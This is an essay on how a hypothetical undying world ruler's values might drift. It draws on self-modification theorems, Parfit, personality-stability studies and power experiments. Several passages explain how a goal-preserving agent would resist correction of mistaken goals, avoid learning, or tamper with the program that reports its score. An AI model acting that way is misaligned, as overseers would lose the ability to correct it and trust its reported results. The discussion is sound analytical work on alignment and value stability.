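If the president keeps 99% of his remaining values at each upgrade, he will have 90% of the original set after 10 upgrades, half after 69, 37% after 100 and 0.7% after 500. If he began with 1,000 separate values, about 7 would be left after 500 upgrades, although no single upgrade removed more than 1% of those he still had. At one upgrade a year, 500 upgrades would fill his five centuries. At one a month they would take less than 42 years, and an emulation running at a hundred times human speed could complete them in five months if it upgraded once per subjective month. To have 90% of his values left at the end, he would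 need to keep about 99.98% at every upgrade, and nobody can measure a person's values that precisely.

The 1% figure is invented, and long-term studies of adults give a better idea of how fast people change without upgrades. The calculation also assumes that lost values never return. If a later upgrade sometimes restored what an earlier one had removed, or if some values resisted every upgrade, the loss would level off. But no one has to make a mistake for values to be lost along the chain, since each self can examine its successor, judge it correctly and approve.

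The president could stop the chain by comparing every proposed successor with the man he was in year 0, rather than with his current self. Suppose he requires at least 90% of his year-0 values to remain. He can then take ten upgrades, which leave 90.4%, but he must refuse the eleventh, which would leave 89.5%.

To stay safe in this way, the ruler has to refuse every later upgrade that would alter his values at all, even one that would cure a disease or let him understand a threat to his rule. If he judges upgrades only by how similar his values remain to those he held in year 0, he also has to refuse changes he would reach through reflection. A president who was indifferent to animals in year 0 must stay indifferent, even if studying the arguments would lead him to care about them. He could instead ask whether his year-0 self would endorse the change after hearing everything relevant. That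 would let him learn, but someone would have to work out what a man who no longer exists would say, and the technical methods for checking successors are still only proposals. Under either test, he would keep any cruelty or prejudice that would have survived his year-0 self's reflection.

Later selves must also keep the rule. Alexander suggests that Gandhi swear an oath to stop at five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. After five pills, Gandhi will want to raise the limit to ten. *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* argues more generally that when strong agents are reshaping everything around them, nothing lasts unless something specific makes it last. The arrangement with the friend works because the friend can refuse to return the valuables, but a ruler of the world can order the friend to return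 them.

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit imagined a man in a position like Gandhi's whose wife has the power to refuse him. The man is a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who expects to inherit large estates. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that he will lose his ideals as he gets older. So he signs a document that will automatically give the land away, and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thought she might reasonably feel bound to the young man she made the promise to, and feel that the middle-aged man has no authority to speak for him.

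The president could give the wife's role to an AI system and order it to obey only his year-0 self. The system would have to be strong enough to defeat him and all his other machines, so in any serious conflict it would rule instead of him. The Russian's ideals were also generous, whereas a vindictive president who bound his later self in the same way would prevent himself from freeing anyone if he later felt remorse.

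Parfit believed that what matters in survival is the psychological connection between earlier and later selves, and that this connection comes in degrees. A president who agreed might not care much whether his self 500 years later was alive, since the two would be only weakly connected. He would still have good reason to care what that later self did with the world.

### Theorems about self-modification

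In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) analysed goal preservation mathematically and found that whether an agent keeps its goals depends on how it values the future. In one of their models, the agent chooses an action and its next utility function at each step. They measure its success by adding up utility over time according to its original utility function, with later amounts discounted.

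Suppose the president cares only about national greatness, which he scores from 0 to 1 each year. He expects 0.6 a year if he stays as he is. His doctors offer an edit that would make him perfectly satisfied whatever happens. After the edit he would neglect the country, and greatness would fall to 0.1 by his current standard, but he would score every year as 1. The table applies the paper's three types of agent to this choice.

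| Type of agent | How it values the future | Edit | No edit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goals it will have then | 1 | 0.6 | Accepts |
| Ignorant | By its present goals, expecting to go on acting as it does now | 0.6 | 0.6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | By its present goals, expecting its later self to act on the new ones | 0.1 | 0.6 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues proved that a hedonistic agent does best by its own standards if it gives itself a utility function that scores everything as perfect. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy those scores. An ignorant agent may modify itself for no reason, because it doesn't realise that the change will affect its behaviour. A realistic agent with an optimal starting policy makes only harmless modifications. Bill Hibbard had reached a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but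 he required that the agent modify itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped that requirement, so their result holds even if the agent breaks ties at random.

The theorem assumes an agent that plans perfectly and knows what every modification would do to it. It also assumes that the agent's goals and beliefs about the world don't depend on the modifications themselves, which is a harder condition for a human to meet. A man who wants to become braver, or who is proud of never having changed, cares about the modification as well as its results, so the theorem doesn't cover him. A person may also change from one type to another. The president might reason realistically for ninety years and then, after a bad winter, want only to feel better.

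But a realistic agent will resist correction if someone gave it the wrong goals. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns more about what is worth wanting, it will prefer to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. A president who reasoned this way would refuse the satisfaction edit, but he might also stop reading moral philosophy and send away any adviser who was starting to persuade him.

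The theorem shows that the agent will keep its goal, but not that it will leave alone the information it uses to judge success. The paper's chess-playing agent might still tamper with the program that reports the score. Similarly, a president might refuse to alter his wish for admiration but have his machines fill his screens with admiring crowds that don't exist.

The realistic agent can predict its successor, but a less intelligent mind usually can't predict a more intelligent one in detail, so it has to trust its successor's reasoning. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an agent that acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and that wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, the agent must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same system of logic, the agent must prove this about its own system.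 Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes this impossible. It shows that a system can prove "if *S* is provable in this system, then *S* is true" only when it can already prove *S*. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker logic, but then each generation's logic is weaker than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found only partial solutions.

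Researchers are looking for a property they call "tiling". Abram Demski explains in *Seeking Collaborators* that a set of properties tiles if an agent and its successor can both have them and be sure that no self-modification will remove them. *Working through a small tiling result* traces a toy version of the failure to the demand for one proof of limited length that all later proofs, of any length, can be trusted, and proposes dealing with each new successor as it arises. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that agents who reason with probabilities avoid Löb's obstacle, and sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They assume, among other things, that the agent makes no error about what its later self will judge best. Daily Alignment's *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes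 this assumption and finds that any such error carries over into the result without shrinking or growing. The error remains a permanent obstacle unless the agent reduces it to zero over time.

People don't reason within a fixed system of proofs, so Löb's theorem wouldn't prevent the president from trusting his next self. He would rely on ordinary judgment, which is sometimes wrong. If each upgrade had a one in 10,000 chance of ruining his values without his noticing, the risk would be about 5% over 500 upgrades and 63% over 10,000. That risk per upgrade might be tolerable for a man who has a treatment every year, but it would be reckless for an emulation that adjusted itself every hour.

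De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, pointed out that an agent can also keep its goals unchanged but no longer know what would satisfy them. For example, a machine that has learned classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, its goal refers to things that don't appear in its picture of the world. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the agent must resolve it before it can make any plans.

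In de Blanc's worked example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four places to stand, then learns that there are five. His program looked for a pair of translations between the old and new models of the corridor, one in each direction, that made their predictions match as closely as possible. The best result from ten runs matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle place about evenly between the two old middle ones. The right-hand end therefore kept its value of 1 and the other places stayed at 0, as they should. But if the agent had wanted to stand one step in from the left, the same translation would have given the second place a value of 1 and the middle place a value of about 0.5, although the agent had never had any opinion about a middle place. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it is impractical for anything much larger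 than this example. He adds that humans face these crises too and that researchers should find out how people resolve them.

The president would find several times that his old goals no longer had a clear meaning. He wants to stay in power personally, but after uploading there may be a thousand of him, and he must decide whether "personally" means one copy, all of them or the body in the hospital bed. He wants his country to stay ahead of its rivals, but by year 200 there may be no other countries. He could reinterpret these wishes in several ways that are equally faithful to the originals but lead to very different worlds. His values in year 0 wouldn't settle which to choose, because he had no view on the question then. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by defining utility over the agent's actions and perceptions. De Blanc considers a similar approach, defining goals by perceptions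 alone, but rejects it because the people who build an agent care about the world, not the agent's inputs.

### Judging an upgrade in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can make certain choices in the usual way, by working out how good each outcome would be. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, she imagines a person who could become a vampire. Friends who have already done it say that it is wonderful and that no human could understand it. The person can't know beforehand what being a vampire is like, and the change would replace many of the preferences they would use to judge it. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

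Curiosity is a frightening reason for a ruler to accept an upgrade, because everyone else has to live with what he discovers. Unlike the would-be vampire, he could order a hundred officers to take the upgrade first. He would learn very little from their enthusiasm, but even without knowing what the upgrade feels like, he could watch whether they still visited their children, kept their promises and showed sympathy for anyone. The trial wouldn't show how the upgrade affects someone with absolute power, since none of the officers would have it while he was watching.

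Richard Pettigrew thinks that the ordinary theory of decisions can cope with changing values. A person who doesn't know how much he would value an outcome can assign probabilities to the possibilities, as he does with other unknowns. In his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew proposes that a person should decide by a weighted average of the values of his past, present and future selves. Suppose the president now rates the upgrade at −10 compared with staying as he is, but his upgraded self would rate it at +30. If *w* is the weight he gives his present self, the average is

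−10*w* + 30(1 − *w*),

which is positive whenever *w* is less than 0.75. The rule would therefore tell him to accept unless his present self had at least three quarters of the say. It also needs a common scale for the two ratings, which is as hard to find for two selves as for two people.

A ruler who can design his later self could abuse this rule. If the president's doctors can make his upgraded self rate his life at +3,000, his present self's objections hardly count, and he ends up reasoning much like the hedonistic agent. He could guard against this by giving less weight to later selves who share less of his outlook. If the weights followed the 99% chain, the self after 100 upgrades would count for 37% as much as the present one, and the self after 500 for less than 1%. He could then no longer justify an upgrade just because the resulting self would be thrilled with it. His subjects would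 get no weight under either scheme, because the average includes only his own selves.

Nicholas Agar gives the most direct advice, which is to refuse radical enhancement. He defines this as raising important human abilities to levels that greatly exceed what is now possible for human beings. In his books *Humanity's End* and *Truly Human Enhancement*, he argues that it would cut people off from experiences and attachments that are valuable to them as humans, though he accepts more modest improvements. A radically enhanced person might be sincerely glad of the change, but Agar doesn't think this should reassure anyone beforehand, because the change would also alter the standards the person uses to judge it.

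Agar's advice to the president would depend on the size of the upgrade. He would probably accept a treatment that kept the president's memory as good as it was at thirty, but not one that made ordinary conversation as dull to him as the chatter of toddlers. But a long series of modest upgrades adds up to a radical one, so the limit has to be measured from human beings as they are now, much as the president's rule had to be measured from year 0. A critic could reply that adults love their children even though they can't share their delight in simple games. The reply has some force for a ruler who starts out fond of people. It doesn't address Agar's other worry, that enhancement might create beings with a higher moral status than ours, who might be justified in sacrificing ordinary humans for their own benefit. A ruler might make that sacrifice merely because he believed he had such a status.

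### Boredom and the endless life

A ruler who refuses every upgrade except longer life may still not keep his values. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would be either tedious or no longer worth wanting. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who is 342 years old and, thanks to an elixir, has been 42 for three centuries. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened. She is bored and cold, and she refuses to take the elixir again and dies. Williams thought that anyone whose character stayed the same would eventually share her boredom. If a person's character changed enough to prevent this, he would have little reason now to look forward to that later life, because it would serve none of his present hopes.

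John Martin Fischer replied that some pleasures are repeatable. People don't tire of good food, music and sex if they leave enough time between them, and a varied life could include them for ever. He also pointed out that people's characters change a lot over an ordinary lifetime without making the future worthless to them, as long as the changes happen in ways they can accept. Forgetting may help too, since a man who has forgotten his first hundred banquets can enjoy the next one as if it were new, though he will also have forgotten other things that once mattered to him.

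Fischer's first reply suggests that a ruler who loves music and dinner with friends could keep his values for a very long time. A ruler who lives for victory is worse off, because he can conquer the world only once. When that pleasure runs out, his values may change as he looks for new aims, or he may create enemies to defeat. Unlike Elina Makropulos, who could do little about her boredom except stop taking the elixir, the president could use his power over eight billion people to relieve his.

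A bored president could also remove the boredom itself. In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), Yudkowsky asks whether people would have to remove their own resistance to mindless repetition to enjoy eternal life. If the president treated his boredom as a medical complaint, he would give himself the same defect as Yudkowsky's imagined AI that lacks only a dislike of boredom, and once the treatment had worked he would have no wish to reverse it.

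## Long-term studies of how adults' values change

The longest study of whether people keep the same personality covers 63 years, about an eighth of the president's five centuries. Studies like it are the best available evidence on how a long life affects someone who refuses every upgrade. Most of these studies measure personality traits (lasting patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour), and only a few measure values.

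Someone can stay the same relative to other people or in absolute terms. Suppose the president and his old classmates take a test of vindictiveness every ten years, and he scores highest the first time. If they all mellow by the same amount, he still ranks first, but his level has fallen. If he doesn't change while half the class becomes more vindictive than he is, his level is the same but he drops to the middle of the ranking. Researchers measure stability of rank with a correlation, which is 1 if early scores predict later ones perfectly and 0 if they don't predict them at all. They measure changes in level in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average. It is the president's level that affects the people he rules. A high correlation doesn't show that levels have stayed the same, because it would be 1 even if everyone in the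 country became crueller by the same amount.

### Fifty and sixty years later

In 1960 Project Talent gave personality questionnaires to high-school students across the United States. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared the answers of 1,795 of these students with those they gave fifty years later. On ten scales, including calmness, tidiness and self-confidence, the average correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.23.

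Part of the shortfall comes from the questionnaire, because scores vary even when people haven't changed. When 38 other people took the test twice, two weeks apart, their scores on most scales correlated at around 0.8. A simple correction divides the fifty-year correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. On the tidiness scale, that gives 0.30/√(0.88 × 0.80), or 0.36, which matches the study's more elaborate method. The corrected average for all ten scales was 0.31. At that correlation, if scores follow a bell curve, a teenager in the top half of the group had a 60% chance of being in the top half fifty years later, compared with 50% by luck alone.

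Levels changed too, by an average of 0.63 standard deviations. Most of the change was towards what psychologists call maturity, as people became calmer, more responsible and more considerate. On any one scale, about 40% of people changed by more than measurement error could easily explain, and 98% did so on at least one scale.

*Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) found even less stability of rank. Teachers had rated 1,208 Scottish children on six characteristics, such as perseverance and conscientiousness. Sixty-three years later, 174 of them rated themselves and asked someone who knew them well to do the same. The later ratings showed no significant positive correlation with the teachers' ratings on any of the six characteristics. A more complex model that allowed for differences between kinds of rater gave stability coefficients of 0.26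 for stability of moods and 0.22 for conscientiousness, but it needed strong assumptions.

Damian and colleagues suspect that these low figures come from changing the raters and from using only one question for each characteristic. The Scottish data partly support this. At 77, participants' ratings of themselves correlated at only 0.26 to 0.48 with ratings made at the same time by people who knew them well. Teachers' ratings from 1950 could hardly have correlated better with the ratings at 77, even if the pupils had never changed. The people who took part at 77 had also been brighter and more dependable children than average, and a narrower range of people tends to lower correlations. The Scottish study is therefore weak evidence that none of these characteristics lasts.

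Both studies began in adolescence, when people change quickly, but the president takes power in his sixties. Roberts (2000) combined 152 studies and found that correlations between people's trait scores about seven years apart rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife* (Atherton, Sutin and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,110 Mexican-origin adults for twelve years and found correlations of 0.66 to 0.80 for the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience).

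So the president would start at what may be the most stable age. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, describe conflicting evidence on whether stability falls again in old age. Bleidorn (2022) adds that earlier estimates for some ages, including old age, often came from only a handful of studies. Her team's meta-analysis, *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), also found that narrow traits and maladaptive ones, meaning those that cause people trouble, were less stable than broad, healthy ones. A ruler's worst habits might therefore change sooner than his general temperament.

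*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent figures on how average trait levels change with age. It combines eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands to estimate the average level of each trait at every age from 15 to 90. Extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations and openness by 0.54, while conscientiousness rose by 0.48. The surveys didn't follow anyone for all 75 years, so the estimates join together data from people observed at different ages.

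Changes of this size are large by the standards of psychology, but too small to matter much to the argument about takeover. Someone who starts at the average and moves by a whole standard deviation passes about a third of the population, and about a sixth is still further from the average. But if the change continued at the same rate for 500 years, the president's extraversion would fall by more than five standard deviations, and only about one person in ten million would be as withdrawn as he was.

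### Traits and values

Personality traits don't determine what someone wants. A calm, tidy, responsible man can run a hospital or a secret police force, and the maturing that Damian and colleagues observed would make the president better at either. One of their scales, social sensitivity, comes closer to measuring values. It covers the tendency to put oneself in another's place, and it rose by about one standard deviation, although the participants were describing themselves.

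Most research on values uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorts basic values into four broad groups. Self-enhancement (power and achievement) is the opposite of self-transcendence (concern for other people and nature), and openness to change (independence and novelty) is the opposite of conservation (security and tradition). *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, a twelve-year study of Dutch adults, reports that a review by Schwartz found that older people care more about conservation and self-transcendence and less about the other two groups. If ageing causes this, an ambitious president might become less eager for power and more attached to tradition.

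But comparing old people with young ones can't show that ageing causes the differences in their values, because the old also grew up in a different world. To separate the two, researchers have to follow the same people, and few have done so for long. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* reviews earlier studies, most of which lasted between three months and three years, the longest of these in New Zealand. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used 18 years of data on 1,209 highly educated German peace activists and 26 years of data from a representative sample of Germans. In both groups, people's values kept changing in adulthood, though more slowly than earlier in life.

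The surveys that Wright and colleagues combined also measured something close to a value, the importance people gave to religion. Between ages 15 and 90, the rises and falls in its average added up to 0.97 standard deviations, the smallest total among the 32 characteristics they compared this way and less than for any of the Big Five personality traits. This is slight evidence that what people care about most deeply changes less than their temperament. But because the figure tracks only the average, some people who became religious may have cancelled out others who lost their religion.

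All these questionnaires list familiar human concerns. They can detect that someone now cares more about tradition and less about success, but they would miss any wish that nobody thought to list, probably including an alien value.

### Temporary and lasting changes of mind

People often give different answers when a survey repeats a question. They may have changed their minds for good, or they may have a settled view and just be in a different mood. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) presents a way to compare these explanations using three interviews with each person.

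Suppose a woman answers a question about immigration in 2006, 2008 and 2010. If her changes of mind last, her 2008 answer should predict her 2010 answer better than her 2006 answer does, because it reflects any change since 2006. If she only wavers around a settled view, the two earlier answers should predict the last one equally well. Kiley and Vaisey applied this reasoning to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. The results were complex but fit settled views somewhat better than lasting change. Kiley's dissertation, *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, also examines whether such a person has a durable opinion at all or assembles an answer on the spot from stored considerations.

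A four-year test can miss slow change. Suppose temporary moods contribute 40 units to the variance of people's answers (the square of the standard deviation), while lasting changes add 1 unit a year. After four years, lasting changes contribute 4 units, which are hard to detect against the 40 from moods. After 300 years, they contribute 300, while moods still contribute 40. A person whose values looked stable in every short survey could therefore have very different values after 300 years.

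*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) makes this criticism of short surveys using six long-running ones. It proposes that early life has lasting effects on people but that they can still change permanently as adults, especially after major transitions. Even rare permanent changes matter for an undying ruler, because he has time for many of them.

### From fifty years to three hundred

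The same uncertainty makes it hard to extend the personality studies to centuries. Suppose that a perfect test of some trait, with no measurement error, gives a correlation of 0.8 over ten years. Perhaps everything about the trait slowly decays, so that the correlation after *t* years is

0.8^(*t*/10).

Or perhaps 60% of the variation between people is permanent and only the rest decays, halving every ten years:

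0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5^(*t*/10).

These numbers are invented, but 0.8 is close to what Atherton and colleagues found for their most stable trait. The table also gives the chance that someone who starts in the top half of the population is in the top half later.

| Years | Correlation if everything decays | Chance of top half | Correlation if 60% is permanent | Chance of top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 80% | 0.80 | 80% |
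| 50 | 0.33 | 61% | 0.61 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 53% | 0.60 | 70% |
| 300 | 0.001 | 50% | 0.60 | 70% |

A researcher who followed people for ten years could not tell these models apart. Under one model, the president's original character is no help in predicting his character after 300 years, while under the other it is almost as good a predictor as it was after 50 years.

Damian and colleagues found a corrected correlation of 0.31, close to the 0.33 that complete decay predicts. But their participants were about 16 at the start, and the second model, in which some variation is permanent, fits the result equally well if people change enough while growing up. Suppose growing up reduces the correlation to 0.5 by the age of 26, and blurs the permanent and temporary parts equally. If 60% of adult variation is permanent, the correlation over the next forty years is 0.625, and the correlation over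 all fifty is 0.5 × 0.625, or 0.31. With the same change before 26, complete decay afterwards would give only 0.20.

Other evidence suggests that part of personality does last. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021), a psychologist's review of early studies, uses one of them to estimate that personality correlates at 0.96 from one year to the next. At a constant rate of decay, this would fall to about 0.65 after ten years and 0.13 after fifty. The review doubts that the rate is constant, and Damian and colleagues found a fifty-year correlation more than twice as high as 0.13. They cite an earlier estimate that correlations starting in adolescence should level off at about 0.20 before correction for error, close to their own uncorrected 0.23. An earlier post on the same blog, *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019), reports a model in which about 70%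 of the reliable variation in personality is stable.

Studies that began with adults don't settle how much of the variation in values is permanent. Harris and colleagues describe one in which Harvard graduates' scores at about 22 had correlations of only 0.19 to 0.38 with their scores at 67. In another, which followed men for thirty years from middle age, the correlations were 0.28 to 0.74, depending on the scale. None of these figures allows for measurement error. Overall, the evidence favours some permanent variation over none, but the permanent share could be anywhere from about a quarter to 70%. The lower figure comes from people first tested as teenagers, so it is probably too low for a man of sixty.

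Complete decay would also be less alarming than it sounds, because a correlation of zero means that the president after 300 years resembles someone picked at random from the population. A sadist would almost certainly have become kinder and a saint worse, but neither would have become alien. That would happen only if his changes accumulated with nothing pulling him back, as in the random walk that Hanson sees in history.

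The fifty-year study offers a rough test of this. In a pure random walk, the correlation between early and late scores equals the early spread of scores divided by the late spread. One scale, leadership, used the same questions both times, and its corrected correlation was 0.32. A random walk with that correlation would have made scores about three times as spread out in people's sixties as in their teens, but the standard deviation rose only from 0.27 to 0.33. People's overall patterns of traits also became more typical with age. The average correlation between a person's pattern and the group's average pattern rose from 0.51 at age 16 to 0.62 fifty years later.

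Something therefore seems to keep people within the usual human range, at least for fifty years. The test is imperfect because scores can't go below 0 or above 1, which would hide some of the spread. It also concerns a trait, and nobody has shown that values behave the same way.

### Ageing and company

No study has followed anyone beyond a normal lifespan, and some of the change observed comes from physical ageing. In the surveys that Wright and colleagues analysed, people's health limitations rose by about two standard deviations between 15 and 90, and they exercised far less, which may partly explain why they also became less outgoing. A president whose body never aged past sixty might never become withdrawn, in which case the five-standard-deviation change would not happen. But if physical decline also makes old people less interested in power, his interest would not fade either.

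The Dutch twelve-year study lists three sources of change in adult values that Schwartz proposed: physical decline; upheaval in society, such as war, famine or economic crisis; and events in a person's own life, such as marriage, parenthood or retirement. Anti-ageing treatment would remove the first, and a world ruler would have a good deal of control over the second. He would never have to retire. He might have children at 400, after raising dozens of earlier families, but no study has measured how parenthood would affect a person's values in those circumstances.

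The participants also spent those fifty years among other people. A teacher who became cruel would hear from parents and a headmaster, and a husband who became cold might lose his wife. If such consequences kept people's personalities within the usual range, the pull toward that range would be much weaker for a ruler whom nobody dares to correct. If the pull comes from the human body and brain, he would keep it for as long as he kept those. The studies can't separate the two explanations, because everyone in them had both a human brain and other people to answer to. They also don't show how great power, drugs or brain injury affect someone's values.

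### Expecting to stay the same

A ruler's own predictions would be a poor guide to how much he will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past ten years, how much they expected them to change in the next ten, or both. Young, middle-aged and older people all believed they had changed a lot and would change relatively little from then on. The psychologists concluded that people see the present as the moment when they finally became who they will be for the rest of their lives.

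Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of their past selves. If people exaggerate how different they used to be, the error might be in their memories rather than their predictions. A better test would ask people for predictions and then measure how much they changed.

Wright and colleagues did measure actual change, but they asked participants about people in general. They had 887 Americans rate how much 25 characteristics change, on average, between ages 15 and 90. The participants rated the Big Five personality traits among the most stable, changing less than health, income and self-esteem. In the survey data, the Big Five changed about as much as most of the other characteristics, and often more. This shows that people underestimate how much personality changes in general, but not that each person underestimates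 his own change, which is what the illusion requires.

If the illusion is real, the president will feel at every age that his character is settled. He would see little need for the document that Parfit's nobleman signed, since he wouldn't expect to lose his ideals. He might also agree to a treatment that fixed his values for ever, because he would think he was giving up nothing. He would feel just as sure at 300 as at 60, but he might want to fix quite different values.

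## Experiments on power and records of long-serving rulers

Few of the adults in those long-term studies ever had power over many people. To study the effects of power, psychologists have given volunteers a little of it, or just the feeling of having it. Much of their work builds on *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, a 2003 paper by Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson. They defined power as the ability to change other people's condition by giving or withholding resources or by punishing them. They proposed that a powerful person notices rewards, feels more enthusiasm, judges quickly and acts on impulse, because he has many rewards within reach and few people can interfere. They expected a powerless person to watch for threats, think carefully and hold back, because he depends on others.

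If power lets people act on desires they already have, a secure president will behave differently but may not want anything new. For example, a clerk who starts telling cruel jokes after becoming head of his department may have wanted to tell them for years.

### Experiments on perspective-taking

In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and three colleagues tested whether power makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. In one experiment, 57 students wrote about a time when they had power over someone or when someone had power over them, then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. A third of the students who had recalled being powerful drew the E so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the others. In another experiment, students imagined eating a dreadful meal at a restaurant that a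 colleague had recommended, then sending him a sarcastic email that called it marvellous. The colleague knew nothing about the meal, but students who had written about being powerful were more inclined to expect him to notice the sarcasm.

Most replications of these experiments did not find the effect. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole et al., 2016) tested the link between power and perspective-taking on 2,969 people. The gap between the two groups was 0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.10), compared with 0.77 in the original study. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) repeated the letter E test. The original percentages imply that remembering power multiplied the odds of a self-centred E by about 3.6. Across the replication samples, the odds ratio was 0.85 (interval 0.55 to 1.33), which was too imprecise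 to show whether power had any effect.

Galinsky and others have replied to such doubts. In *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, Lammers, Dubois and colleagues ran four experiments and found that the effects of remembering power shrink, or even reverse, when people struggle to think of an example. This might explain some of the failures to replicate. It also makes the method a poor guide to absolute rule, since an absolute ruler would have no trouble remembering a time when someone obeyed him.

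Participants who have just written about being powerful may also guess what the experimenter expects and act accordingly. Many studies compare people who feel powerful with people who feel powerless, so the whole difference could come from the powerless becoming more careful. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018) reviewed the field with a focus on these neglected low-power participants in *Low power individuals in social power research*. Psychologists call this sort of prompt priming, and priming experiments have generally replicated poorly. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) found 52 attempts by independent teams to repeat such experiments, and none produced a significant result in the original direction.

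Even if the effect on the letter E were reliable, it would be weak evidence about values. It would show whose viewpoint comes to mind first, but people can overlook someone's viewpoint and still care about them. Concern for other people's troubles is closer to a value. FORRT's *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records an attempt with 265 people to repeat a study of power and such concern. Those who felt powerful did not differ significantly from those who felt powerless.

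### Experiments on generosity and greed

Other experiments have measured how a temporary sense of power affects helping, donating, cooperating and similar behaviour. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results and found an average effect close to zero, both when experimenters put people in charge of something and when they only asked them to recall having power. Power made participants more generous by 0.75 standard deviations in ten results where other people could see the behaviour, and less generous by 0.37 in thirteen where nobody could, though the confidence interval for the second figure just includes zero. These averages need checking, because the paper lists some negative effects with confidence intervals that lie entirely above zero.

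If the pattern is real, powerful people in these experiments may have been generous to gain a good reputation. A president who stopped caring about admiration might then become less generous, even if his concern for other people had not changed.

An average effect near zero can also hide large effects in opposite directions. In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles and colleagues first measured people's moral identity, which is how important being fair, kind and honest is to their sense of who they are. In one of their studies, students wrote about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool of 500. Every point improved their own chance of winning $100, but the pool would run out if people took too many. After writing about an ordinary day, students took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity.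 After writing about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5. The experiment had about a hundred students and used the same unreliable memory task, so it is suggestive at best.

In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues made some participants leaders and let them decide how much real money they and their followers would receive. Some options raised the leader's pay but reduced the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders who had more followers or more options to choose from chose these options more often. In a second experiment, with 240 people, leaders made repeated decisions. Those who had scored as honest behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot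 of power and high natural testosterone.

Bendahan's experiments are better evidence than the memory tasks because the leaders could take other people's money. But a leader may take more when he has more ways to do so, even if his values haven't changed. The games also ended the same day, whereas the president would stay in power indefinitely, so they can't show whether the habit would persist outside the game.

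### Whether power changes, reveals or selects

A powerful person's bad behavior reflects value drift only if power changed what they want. Power may instead have let them do what they always wanted. They may also have gained power because they were already that kind of person.

Power seemed to amplify differences that already existed among the students in DeCelles's study, which fits the idea that power reveals what people are like. Galinsky and colleagues (2008) argued for something similar, linking power to more goal-directed behaviour and less influence from the situation. In one of their experiments, powerful negotiators acted more on their usual concern for others, or lack of it, and took less notice of their opponent's reputation.

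In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, part of a discussion of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that later dictators are usually a big improvement on the first because they are selected differently. In his view, revolutions reward bloodthirsty true believers who will take risks, while stable regimes attract squeamish opportunists, who greatly outnumber the believers after two generations. Caplan thinks hereditary rulers face the least selection for cruelty and ambition and are the dictators most likely to give up power peacefully. The president is at the worst end of this scale because he fought his way to control of the whole world, and if he never dies, no milder successor will follow him.

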